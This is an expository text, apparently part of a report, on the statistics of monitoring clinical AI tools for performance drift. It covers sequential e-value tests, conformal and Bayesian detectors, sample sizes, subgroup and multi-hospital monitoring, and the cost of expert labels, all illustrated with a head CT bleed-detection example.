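Many sequential tests use *e-values*. An e-value is a number that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money a hospital holds while betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the tool still misses 10% of bleeds, and the hospital starts with one unit of play money and bets that the tool now misses 20%. Each miss multiplies its money by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each detection multiplies it by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89. If the tool still misses only 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.80/0.90) = 1, so the hospital gains nothing on average. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift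 Corrections* (2026) gives the theorem that turns this into a test, *Ville's inequality*. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm at 20 units therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

On a logarithmic scale, these are the CUSUM's increments, 0.693 and −0.118, and the limit is ln 20, or 3.0. After sensitivity falls to 80%, the total rises by an average of 0.0444 per bleed, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.0444 = 67 bleeds on average, or three weeks of labels. The monthly test needed 100 bleeds for 87% power.

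The test needs about 67 bleeds if the bet matches the actual drop in sensitivity. If sensitivity falls only to 85%, the average gain shrinks to 0.004 and the test needs almost 800 bleeds. A hospital that doesn't know what size of drop to expect can divide its starting money among several bets, and the total is still a valid e-value.

The figure also assumes that the test starts when the change happens. Suppose it starts at release instead and the tool works well for a year. Over those 1,200 bleeds, the logarithm of the money falls to about −44. If sensitivity then drops to 80%, the test needs about 1,060 more bleeds, or more than ten months, to make up that loss and raise an alarm. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero, but each return to zero is a new chance for a false alarm. With the same limit of ln 20, it would raise a false alarm about every 630 bleeds,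 or six months.

Shin and colleagues connect the two approaches. An *e-detector* combines sequential tests, one starting at each possible time of change, and raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the classic CUSUM is also an e-detector. The guarantee does not require independent or identically distributed cases, but it is conservative. To guarantee an average of at least ten years, or 12,000 bleeds, between false alarms, the hospital would set the limit at ln 12,000 = 9.4 and take about 196 bleeds to detect the drop to 80%. If it could assume the cases were independent, a limit of 5.8 would give about the same ten years with a delay of about 115 bleeds.

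### Following a model's error as labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a sequential version of the tolerated-drop test. The hospital uses labeled baseline cases to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate at release. After each new label or batch of labels, it updates a lower confidence bound on the error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerated increase.

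The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If the baseline bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the sequence has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the lifetime risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method works for any measure that averages a bounded penalty over cases, such as the share of wrong answers. The AUROC isn't such a measure because it is calculated from pairs of patients.

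Allowing for an uncertain baseline makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 baseline cases, the upper bound on the baseline error rate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of five points, the test raised an alarm only when there was enough evidence that the new error rate was more than about 7.5 points above the measured baseline.

The experiments on real data used small, non-medical images. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, distorted the images in several ways and tested for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently caused an alarm, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs of objects, all three levels of artificial fog visibly changed the images, but only the thickest consistently caused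 an alarm. These results support testing performance directly, but they do not show how the method behaves with rare outcomes or few labels.

When error rates drift, the null hypothesis is about the average error since monitoring began, and that average can hide a late rise in errors. Suppose the head CT tool misses 10% of bleeds for a year and 20% from then on. With a five-point tolerance, the limit is 15%, and the average since release exceeds it only after another full year. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that solves this problem by starting a new test at every time point, but it controls the average run length (the expected time to a false alarm) instead of the lifetime risk of one.

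Labels that arrive late and in batches do not by themselves invalidate the test, but they delay the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran no experiment on this. Delays can bias the monitor when they depend on the outcome. If a model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital learns of a death when it happens but can confirm survival only on day 30. A monitor that counted every label on arrival would overstate the death rate among recent patients. The hospital should add each patient on day 30, whatever the outcome.

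In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) changed the null hypothesis to one in which the error rate stays below a limit ε at every time, not just on average. After each case, their test multiplies the money by 1 + λ(*z* − ε), where *z* is the penalty on that case and λ may depend only on earlier cases. For ε = 10% and λ = 1.11, a miss doubles the money and a detection multiplies it by 0.89, as in the head CT bet. The method makes no assumption about how the data shift, but it requires the label to arrive after each decision. Some other sequential tests need no labels but make stronger assumptions, and others select which cases to label.

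*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) applies the same bets to proposed corrections. After each outcome, the evidence for the correction is multiplied by the probability the corrected model gave that outcome, divided by the probability the original model gave it. For the scan whose risk of bleeding fell from 50% to 33% after the correction for fewer bleeds, the evidence is multiplied by 0.67/0.50, or about 1.33, if the scan shows no bleed, and by about 0.67 if it shows one. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) extends the idea to corrections in general and adds a second limit, at which the user stops the test in favor of the original model.

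### Many monitors at once

A sequential test controls false alarms over time for one monitor. Timans and colleagues note that their guarantee does not hold jointly across the many decision thresholds they track in parallel. A hospital with 20 monitors needs a further correction to control false alarms across all of them.

Applying a Bonferroni correction to many monitors greatly reduces statistical power. An alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. At a 10% rate, staff may look for a problem that isn't there after about one alarm in ten. Dolin and colleagues recommend two such methods, e-BH and SAFFRON, but don't explain them.

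*e-BH* takes one e-value from each of K monitors and ranks them from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα) and raises an alarm for the top k monitors. With 20 monitors and α = 10%, the threshold is 200 for one alarm, 100 for two and 50 for four. Suppose the four largest e-values are 150, 120, 90 and 70, and the other 16 are all 1. The fourth exceeds 50, so the hospital investigates the top four monitors. Bonferroni would have raised no alarms, because it requires an e-value of at least 200 from each monitor. e-BH works even when the e-values depend on one another, which matters because monitors often share patients.

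If the hospital only wants to know whether anything is wrong, it can average the e-values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an average of e-values is also a valid e-value, even if they are dependent. Here the average is 22.3, which exceeds 20, so the hospital can conclude at the 5% level that at least one monitor has detected a real problem.

*SAFFRON* handles tests that arrive one after another. It starts with a budget of permitted error, which only tests with large p-values, for example above 0.5, reduce. Every alarm restores part of the budget. The standard proof that SAFFRON controls false discoveries assumes independent p-values, so e-BH is safer when monitors share patients.

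Neither method distinguishes important alarms from trivial ones. If 18 monitors correctly detect harmless changes in scanner settings and two others raise false alarms about missed bleeds, only 10% of the alarms are false, even though both alarms about bleeds are wrong. A hospital should therefore put the few monitors that directly concern patient safety in a separate group.

### Bayesian, conformal and continually updated alternatives

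*Bayesian change-point detection* calculates the probability that a change has occurred and when. It starts from a *prior*, an initial estimate of how likely a change is, and updates it with each case. Clinical managers usually want to know the probability of a change, which a false-alarm rate doesn't give them. When the head CT tool missed 16 of 100 bleeds, the 4% test raised an alarm. Those results are 3.3 times as probable at 80% sensitivity as at 90%. If these are the only two possibilities and the hospital had given a drop to 80% a 5% chance beforehand, the probability of a drop is now 15%. If the hospital had given it a 20% chance, the probability is now 45%.

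Dolin and colleagues object that hospitals rarely have reliable priors, that the method requires a lot of computation for complex data, and that it shows when something changed but not where. The example supports the first objection. The other two are weaker for a single measure such as sensitivity, because the calculation is trivial and an ordinary test of average sensitivity does not locate the problem either.

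A *conformal test martingale* bets on the rank of each new case. The monitor scores how unusual the case is, for instance by the gap between prediction and outcome, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable, then every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. A run of unusually high ranks makes the money grow. The user doesn't need to model the data or set a tolerated margin.

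The best evidence for this approach comes from *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with the sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three public datasets after changing the relation between inputs and outcomes. On medical spending data, the average detection delay was 116 cases, against 537 for the sequential tests, and the ratios were similar on the other two datasets. Most of the difference disappeared when both methods used versions that restart. The delays were then 102 and 111 cases on the spending data, and practically equal on bicycle rentals.

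*WATCH* also reweights earlier cases to allow for mild changes in the inputs, so a somewhat younger patient population doesn't necessarily cause an alarm. A second monitor checks the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. This answers part of the criticism by Dolin and colleagues, who write that conformal methods can't distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. Their other criticism, that these methods are reactive because the alarm comes after performance has dropped, applies equally to their own performance tests.

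A more serious limitation is that conformal monitors can miss a harmful shift that begins early. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they never detected a shift that was present from the first case, because every case resembled the ones before it. Even when 100 normal cases came first, many runs missed the change.

*Continual learning* replaces the frozen model with one that keeps updating. Feng and colleagues argue that regular updates can improve a model as well as maintain it, and that they reduce the number of patients exposed to a model that has gone wrong. Dolin and colleagues reply that updating needs frequent labels, leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine and can reduce accuracy without anyone noticing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge similar risks, including *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new data overwrite what the model learned earlier. They describe procedures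 that approve each proposed update only after a hypothesis test, so updating increases the number of tests needed.

Updating a model automatically in response to alarms can also make its errors larger. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) let a conformal monitor control the updates of forecasting models. During one disturbance in a weather series, alarms kept triggering stronger adjustments, and one model's peak error reached 12 times that of a version that updated without the monitor.

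### Correlated and seasonal cases

Han and Qu ran that monitor at a 5% false-alarm rate on five real series, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. All 135 runs raised an alarm, although at most about seven should have if the cases had been exchangeable. On artificial exchangeable data, the same procedure raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. E-detectors also raised an alarm in every run on the real series, even with a limit of 100,000.

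The real series may have contained genuine changes, so Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data with no drift. It still raised alarms in all 60 runs. Their forecasts covered 96 steps, so consecutive labels shared 95 of 96 values. Head scans from different patients are far less correlated. But if a model predicted every hour whether a patient would need intensive care in the next 24 hours, its labels would overlap almost as much, because consecutive labels would share 23 of their 24 hours.

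Even mild correlation between results can cause more false alarms. Suppose the 100 bleeds in a month come from 50 patients with two scans each, and the tool always gives both scans the same result. The chance of 16 or more misses from an unchanged tool rises from 4% to 12%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 39% to 79%. The hospital can avoid this by counting each patient once. A sequential test doesn't remove the problem, because after a miss on a patient's first scan, the chance of a miss on the second is 100% instead of 10%.

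The permutation test that Dolin and colleagues recommend assumes exchangeability, the same assumption they criticize conformal methods for making. They consider it fragile in healthcare, where cases are correlated by time, site and treatment. For their own test, they assume independent cases within each period and leave dependence over time to future work.

Seasons cause a similar problem. If the tool misses 8% of bleeds in summer and 12% in winter, its yearly average is still 10%, but the monthly test has a 14% chance of an alarm in each winter month. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the value from known sources of variation, such as the season, and monitoring the difference between the predicted and observed values. Another solution is to choose a statistic that the season doesn't affect. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does this for models that predict loan defaults. Its test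 takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only whether the model's scores still separate the borrowers who defaulted from the others as they should. A hospital could treat winter flu cases in the same way.

Han and Qu recommend checking the false-alarm rate of the installed system as well as the theory behind it. A hospital can do this by replaying labeled cases from a period when it believes the tool was stable and counting the alarms. That period has to include at least one full year to cover seasonal variation.

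## How many labeled cases a test needs

With 100 labeled bleeds, the monthly head CT test had an 87% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80%, but only a 43% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. A hospital planning its monitoring has to start instead with the drop it wants to detect and the error rates it can accept, and then calculate how many labels it needs.

### The sample-size formula

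Let p₀ be the sensitivity at release, p₁ the lower sensitivity the hospital wants to detect, and n the number of labeled bleeds. If the true sensitivity is p, the observed sensitivity varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital sets its alarm limit 1.645 standard deviations below p₀, because 5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. For 80% power, the same limit must lie 0.842 standard deviations above p₁, so that 80% of results from the degraded tool fall below it. Setting the two expressions for the limit equal and solving for n gives

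n = ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 90% to 80%, the numerator is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² = 0.69 and the denominator is 0.01, so n is 69. Only 5% of head scans show bleeding, so reviewers have to label about 1,380 randomly chosen scans to find 69 bleeds.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Labeled bleeds | Randomly chosen scans | Months of the hospital's scans | Extra missed bleeds among those labeled |
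|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 29,420 | 14.7 | 29 |

The size of the drop matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Halving the drop from ten points to five almost quadruples the number of labels needed. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, ask how many patients a tool must misclassify before a statistical test can detect a drop. The last column gives the number for the head CT tool. A smaller drop causes fewer extra errors each month but more in total before the test is likely to detect it.

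Stricter error rates increase the number of labeled cases a test needs, but by less than smaller drops do. For the fall to 85%, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the requirement from 253 bleeds to 362. Keeping the power at 80% but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.42%, the Bonferroni level for 12 monthly tests, increases it to about 480.

A tolerated margin can increase the number of labeled cases needed by more than either. With a known baseline sensitivity of 90% and a tolerance of five points, the null hypothesis includes every sensitivity down to 85%. A fall to 80% is then only five points beyond the margin, and detecting it takes 342 bleeds instead of 69.

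The normal approximation slightly overstates power for small samples. Under the exact binomial distribution, 69 bleeds give 75% power to detect the fall to 80%, and the hospital needs 78 bleeds for 80% power.

Each of these numbers is for a single test. A hospital that checked for a five-point drop every quarter, using new cases each time, would have to label about 5,060 of its 6,000 scans every quarter.

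*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating power before monitoring starts and treating the absence of an alarm as uninformative if the power to detect the smallest relevant change was below 80%. The exact cutoff is a convention, since 79% power is nearly as good as 81%.

### Rare conditions, false flags and missed cases

The formula gives the number of bleeds needed, and the number of scans depends on how common bleeds are. If 1% of scans showed bleeding instead of 5%, detecting the fall to 85% would take 25,300 scans. Estimating sensitivity precisely can take more labels than detecting a drop. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within two percentage points requires 864 bleeds. The investigators expected bleeding on 30% of their scans,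 so they planned for 2,880 scans. At the invented hospital, where 5% of scans show bleeding, finding 864 bleeds would take 17,280 scans, or almost nine months of scans.

Monitoring specificity takes far fewer labeled scans than monitoring sensitivity, because nearly all scans are free of bleeding and count toward it. Detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% takes 150 scans without bleeding, which reviewers would find among about 158 random scans. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* based its sample size on sensitivity for this reason, and was expected to have ample power for specificity.

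A real audit of a head CT tool shows the same imbalance. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, wanted 100 to 125 bleeds and expected to need about 1,400 scans. Thirty radiologists reviewed 1,315 randomly selected scans and found 112 bleeds, of which the tool had flagged 96. The tool's agreement with the radiologists on bleeds, calculated like sensitivity, had a 95% interval of 77.8% to 91.6%. On scans without bleeding, the interval was 92.8% to 95.5%, about a fifth as wide. A monitoring test with 112 bleeds would have about an even chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%.

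Monitoring positive predictive value also requires few labels, because reviewers only have to look at flagged scans. In the head CT example, detecting a fall from 49% to 39% takes 152 flagged scans, less than a month's supply. But predictive value also falls in a label shift, so an alarm may only mean that bleeds have become rarer.

Reviewing only flagged scans can't reveal missed bleeds. If the head CT tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the number of correctly flagged bleeds would drop from 90 a month to 80, and the positive predictive value from 49% to 46%. Eighty correct flags could mean that the tool caught 80 of 100 bleeds, or 80 of 89 in a month with fewer bleeds. Telling these apart requires checking the unflagged scans for bleeds.

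In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, radiologists had read all 4,946 consecutive scans independently of the software's flags. Their reports showed that the software had missed 33 of 267 known bleeds. A neuroradiologist reviewed only the 162 cases where the software and the radiologists disagreed. This saved much expert review, but it couldn't find bleeds that both had missed.

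### Calibration, AUROC and published guidance

The most developed guidance on sample size concerns external validation, a one-time check of a model on new data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose a sample size that makes the confidence interval for each performance measure acceptably narrow. Its example is a model that predicts whether patients hospitalized with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% do. A 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide for the AUROC requires 347 patients. An interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate, and narrowing it to 0.2 requires 2,137.

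These numbers are large even though the outcome is common, and they exceed the popular rule of thumb of 100 patients with the event and 100 without. When Riley and colleagues simulated samples of 100 patients from a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30%.

An interval 0.3 wide is also too wide to detect a moderate loss of calibration. The calibration slope of the intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed fell to 0.88 in the first six months. An interval of about 0.73 to 1.03 would include 1, the slope of a well-calibrated model.

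For the AUROC, Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, provide a formula for the number of cases. With *C* for the expected AUROC, φ for the outcome frequency and SE for the desired standard error, it is

N = ( Aδ + √(A²δ² + 16A(1 − δ)) ) / 4

where A = C(1 − C) / (SE² φ(1 − φ)) and δ = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C). For an AUROC of 0.8 and an interval 0.1 wide, a model needs 302 cases if half of patients have the outcome, and 4,252 if 1.8% do. At a frequency of 5%, the formula gives 1,583. Detecting a fall from 0.82 to 0.78, like the one in Kopanitsa's intensive-care model, would take about 4,000 cases at that frequency, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

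Guidance on monitoring is scarcer. Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI and found one guideline, which gave little help with metrics or statistical methods. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, advised UK departments to audit AI results regularly against a reference standard, but its step-by-step instructions don't specify how many cases to audit.

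Some monitoring studies calculate a sample size. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed a chest X-ray model for COVID-19 in 12 US hospitals. Its investigators calculated that 3,980 predictions would give 80% power if 5% of patients had the disease, and they collected 5,335. But to look for drift, they split these into four periods of about 1,334 images each. At the study's prevalence of 4.8%, each period would contain about 64 positive cases, so the 80% power does not apply to comparisons between periods.

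### Uncertain baselines

The formula treats the sensitivity at release as known. If it is instead estimated from the developer's 500 bleeds, of which 450 were flagged, detecting a fall to 80% takes 78 new bleeds rather than 69, and detecting a fall to 85% takes 456 rather than 253.

Collecting more new labels can't fully compensate for a small baseline. If the developer had tested the tool on 200 bleeds, the power to detect a five-point fall could never exceed about 76%, however many scans the hospital labeled. Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which the FDA cleared in 2025, had 188 scans with bleeding in its clearance study. Hospitals that want to detect small declines should therefore ask vendors how many positive cases they used to calculate a quoted sensitivity, or build a larger baseline of their own soon after installation.

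Comparisons between two unknown sensitivities need many labeled cases for the same reason. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* is the protocol for a trial that compares diagnosis using a real AI tool with diagnosis using a sham one. The trial needs 694 patients with aneurysms, and 5,784 patients in total, to distinguish an expected sensitivity of 75% from 65%. The sample size calculation also allows for 5% of patients dropping out and uses a stricter false-positive rate of 2.5%.

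### High-dimensional data

Tests that compare whole distributions need more cases as the number of variables grows. *AEGIS* describes a monitoring system that runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of 34 variables, with a Bonferroni correction. The correction raises the factor in the alarm limit from 1.36 to 1.90, so a gap of the same size needs about twice as many cases to trigger an alarm. When the system was tested on patients from two hospitals, it detected the difference every time in batches of 500 or more.

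With images, the number depends heavily on what has changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated changes in a set of 130,486 retinal images. Their best method trained a neural network to tell images from the two periods apart and tested it on 500 new images from each. If the network did better than chance, the images had changed. With 500 training images, the method always detected the simulated changes in image quality and in patients' other diseases. It detected a change in the proportion of men and women only 79% of the time, even with 30,000 training images.

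Koch and colleagues compared inputs, so their test needed no labels. Two of the tests that Dolin and colleagues propose, the joint test and the location-of-errors test, compare equally complex data but need a label for every case. At sample sizes like these, few hospitals could run them on raw images. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that higher-dimensional data requires larger samples and can reduce power.

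### Declines hidden in an average

Many tools perform differently in different groups of patients. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a head CT tool had a sensitivity of 94.8% in patients with neurological symptoms and 87.1% in patients with injuries, so an average of the two would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

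Monitoring a group separately takes longer because each group has fewer cases. A group that makes up 10% of the invented hospital's scans has about ten bleeds a month. Collecting the 253 bleeds needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85% in that group would take about 25 months.

Testing a group separately can reveal a large decline in that group much sooner. If sensitivity in this group falls from 90% to 60% and stays the same in everyone else, the hospital's average falls to 87%. Detecting that drop in the average takes 670 bleeds, or almost seven months. A test on the group alone needs 13 bleeds by the exact calculation, which takes about six weeks. Separate monitoring is therefore worthwhile for groups in which the hospital has a particular reason to fear a large decline, such as patients scanned on a new machine.

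The hospital may not know which group to watch. Dolin and colleagues express the search for the worst-affected group as an optimization:

maximize M₀(G) − M₁(G) over all groups G, subject to |G| ≥ r

Here M₀(G) and M₁(G) are the model's performance in group G before and after release, and r is a minimum group size. Without the minimum, the search could pick out a single misclassified patient. Dolin and colleagues would set r on clinical grounds, but r also has to be large enough for a test. If the test is of sensitivity, the hospital should set a minimum number of bleeds, because a group of 200 scans will contain only about ten bleeds.

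*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) illustrates the problem using a related measure, the disagreement between two prediction models. It analyzed 158 groups chosen in advance and required at least 50 patients in each group defined by two characteristics. Heart patients aged 80 or over exceeded the numerical threshold for priority attention, but the group was too small for the test to have adequate power.

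Searching many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm, because the worst one will often look bad by chance. Suppose the hospital divides 400 labeled bleeds equally among 20 groups, and the tool's true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will have a measured sensitivity of 75% or lower.

If the hospital applies a Bonferroni correction for the 20 groups, detecting a fall to 80% in one of them takes 139 bleeds from that group instead of 69. Collecting that many would take 28 months for a group with 5% of the hospital's bleeds. Searching every combination of characteristics takes even more cases. Ten yes-or-no facts about patients define 59,049 groups, if each fact can be set to yes, set to no or ignored. For that many groups, the same formula gives about 315 bleeds in the affected group, which would take more than five years to collect at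 five bleeds a month. This figure is rough, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap.

A common alternative is to search for groups in one set of labeled cases and test the few best candidates in another. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They ran an algorithm on 22,263 images to find 15 groups of images with similar visual features and model outputs, then measured performance on another 22,281 images, with a Bonferroni correction. The model's accuracy was 87% overall, but it ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as age and sex, and from 61% to 92% across the groups the algorithm found.

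Part of that wider range comes from the method. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had called almost every image positive, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. An algorithm that groups images partly by the model's own output will tend to create such groups. The study also measured differences between groups at a single point in time. To find a decline, a hospital would need enough labels for the same groups at baseline.

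### Pooling cases across hospitals

Hospitals that use the same tool can combine their labels. Ten hospitals like the invented one would together have 1,000 bleeds a month, enough to detect a fall to 85% at all ten in about eight days if reviewers labeled every scan. For the group that makes up 10% of scans, the wait would drop from 25 months to 2.5 months. Riley and colleagues suggest combining records across hospitals to enlarge validation studies. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to share audit findings and offers a registry where they can find others that use the same tool.

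To help estimate sensitivity, each hospital can keep its patient records and report only how many bleeds its reviewers found and how many of those the tool missed. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system at two NHS trusts in which chest X-rays stayed on site and only aggregated results left. They set a minimum of 383 X-rays for each patient or image category, such as women or outpatients. That is enough to estimate a proportion of all X-rays in a category to within five points, but if 5% showed a given disease, it would include only about 19 cases. The study did not try to measure diagnostic accuracy, but a network monitoring sensitivity would need far more cases.

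Pooling works best when the same problem affects every hospital, as a faulty software update might. If sensitivity fell to 80% at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled average would fall to 89%. Detecting that drop would take about 5,700 bleeds, or nearly six months of data from all ten. The affected hospital could detect the problem alone with 69 bleeds, in about three weeks. The audit by Pettet and colleagues would have had difficulty detecting a problem at a single hospital, because its 112 bleeds came from 44 hospitals, an average of two to three per hospital.

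Pooled sensitivity can also fall because more of the cases come from hospitals where the tool is less sensitive. Pettet and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the tool they audited had a sensitivity of about 97% in a Swedish stroke registry and 82% in a sample from India. If two hospitals with these sensitivities each supplied half of the bleeds, the pooled figure would be 89.5%. If the second hospital's share rose to 70%, the pooled figure would drop to 86.5%, even though the tool's performance at each hospital was unchanged. A network can avoid mistaking this for a decline in the tool by comparing each hospital with its own baseline and then combining the differences, but each hospital then needs enough labels from its baseline period as well as from the later one.

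## What labels cost and how long they take

Reviewers have to label about 5,060 scans to detect a fall in the head CT tool's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Dolin and colleagues describe labels as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable, but they give no figures. The cost and time depend on where a label comes from. A hospital already has some labels in its records, while others take a specialist most of an hour to produce.

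### Where labels come from

Hospitals have five main sources, listed here from the least extra work to the most.

| Source | Quality | Extra clinician time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in the record, such as death or transfer to intensive care | High for death, lower for events that depend on hospital policy | None | Hours to days after the event |
| Follow-up test or pathology | Often the best evidence of a diagnosis, but only some patients have the test | None if the test was due anyway | Days to months |
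| Existing radiology report | Good, but it contains the radiologist's own mistakes | None, apart from turning text into a yes or no | Hours to a few days |
| Review by one clinician | Varies with the clinician and the question | About 1 to 45 minutes a case | As long as the queue |
| Panel of two or more clinicians | Better than one reviewer when the diagnosis is a matter of judgment | Two or three times as much, plus discussion | Longer than for one reviewer |

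Death is the most reliable outcome in a hospital's records, because other outcomes depend partly on how the hospital works. Kopanitsa notes that transfers to intensive care depend on policy, and that labels for deterioration are affected by capacity. When the intensive care unit is full, doctors keep sicker patients on the ward, and a model that correctly predicted their decline appears to have been wrong because they were never transferred.

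Doctors settle many cancer diagnoses with a tissue sample, but they take one only when they suspect disease. A hospital can't biopsy healthy-looking patients just to check a model's negative predictions. Andersen and colleagues list ethical concerns, scarce resources and delay among the reasons the true answer can be hard to get.

The radiologist's report is the obvious label for the head CT tool, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, the routine reports missed 29 of the 267 known bleeds, almost as many as the 33 the software missed.

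Researchers who want better labels usually ask more than one clinician. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, two radiologists with 4 and 14 years of experience reviewed every head CT and its report without seeing the AI's results, and settled disagreements by discussion. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* used five emergency physicians, who all practiced on a shared set first. Two of them then judged each case, and an additional reviewer resolved any disagreement that persisted.

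A cheaper design uses the second reviewer only at the start. In *Validation of electronic health record-based International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis bleeding*, a research nurse and a cardiologist independently reviewed the first 20 of 433 cases. Once they agreed on 90%, the nurse reviewed the rest alone and referred unclear cases to the cardiologist. But 20 cases give an imprecise estimate of agreement. If two reviewers agree on 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 68% to 99%.

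### Reviewer hours and pay

Published times for reading a head CT vary more than tenfold. In *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow*, radiologists took an average of 69 seconds to check a scan for bleeding. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) measured routine reading, which averaged 8 minutes 25 seconds for unremarkable scans and 13 minutes 34 seconds for scans with bleeds that the AI had correctly flagged. *Time Is Money* (Sexauer and Bestler, 2022) reports the longest average, 14.9 minutes for two radiologists in Basel to read a head CT and complete the report.

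The next table applies these times to 5,060 scans, 253 of them with bleeding. The costs are based on $200 per hour of a radiologist's time, a round number for illustration.

| Type of reading | Hours for 5,060 scans | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check for bleeding only | 97 | $19,000 |
| Routine teleradiology reading | 731 | $146,000 |
| Reading with a full report | 1,257 | $251,000 |

Monitoring needs only a yes or no for each scan, so the shortest reading time, 69 seconds, fits the task best. But a reviewer looking for faint bleeds that a tool has missed may need longer. The Basel figure is probably too high, because it includes writing the report and, as Sexauer and Bestler point out, their department sees many complex cases. A hospital can narrow the range with little effort by timing its own reviewers on the first 50 scans.

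At the teleradiology speed, repeating the test every quarter would occupy one and a half full-time radiologists. A second independent reading of every scan would double that. Most large sets of expert labels have been one-time efforts. For a 2019 competition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) assembled more than 25,000 head CTs with labels from over 60 volunteer radiologists, or roughly 400 scans per radiologist.

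Existing reports can cut the cost by about nine-tenths if a research assistant turns each report into a yes or no and a radiologist rereads only the scans on which the report and the tool disagree. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, people took 2.5 minutes to find one fact in an admission note, which cost 63 to 83 cents at $15 to $20 an hour. At that rate, 5,060 reports would take 211 hours and cost $3,200 to $4,200. If the reports are correct and the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 85%, the radiologist would reread about 240 false flags and 38 missed bleeds, which would take 48 hours at teleradiology speed and cost about $9,600.

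The total is $13,000 to $14,000 instead of $146,000, although bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed stay hidden. Ignoring the unflagged scans would not be worth the savings. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* did not re-evaluate the 2,018 scans that the AI had called negative, so it could not calculate the AI's sensitivity.

Charts take longer to label than images when the reviewer has to piece together a patient's history. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* puts a trained clinician's review at 15 to 20 minutes per record, or 250 to 333 hours per 1,000 patients. Screening a chart for clinical trial eligibility took a coordinator about 20 minutes in *Translating evidence into practice*. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336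 cancer records, or about 46 minutes per record.
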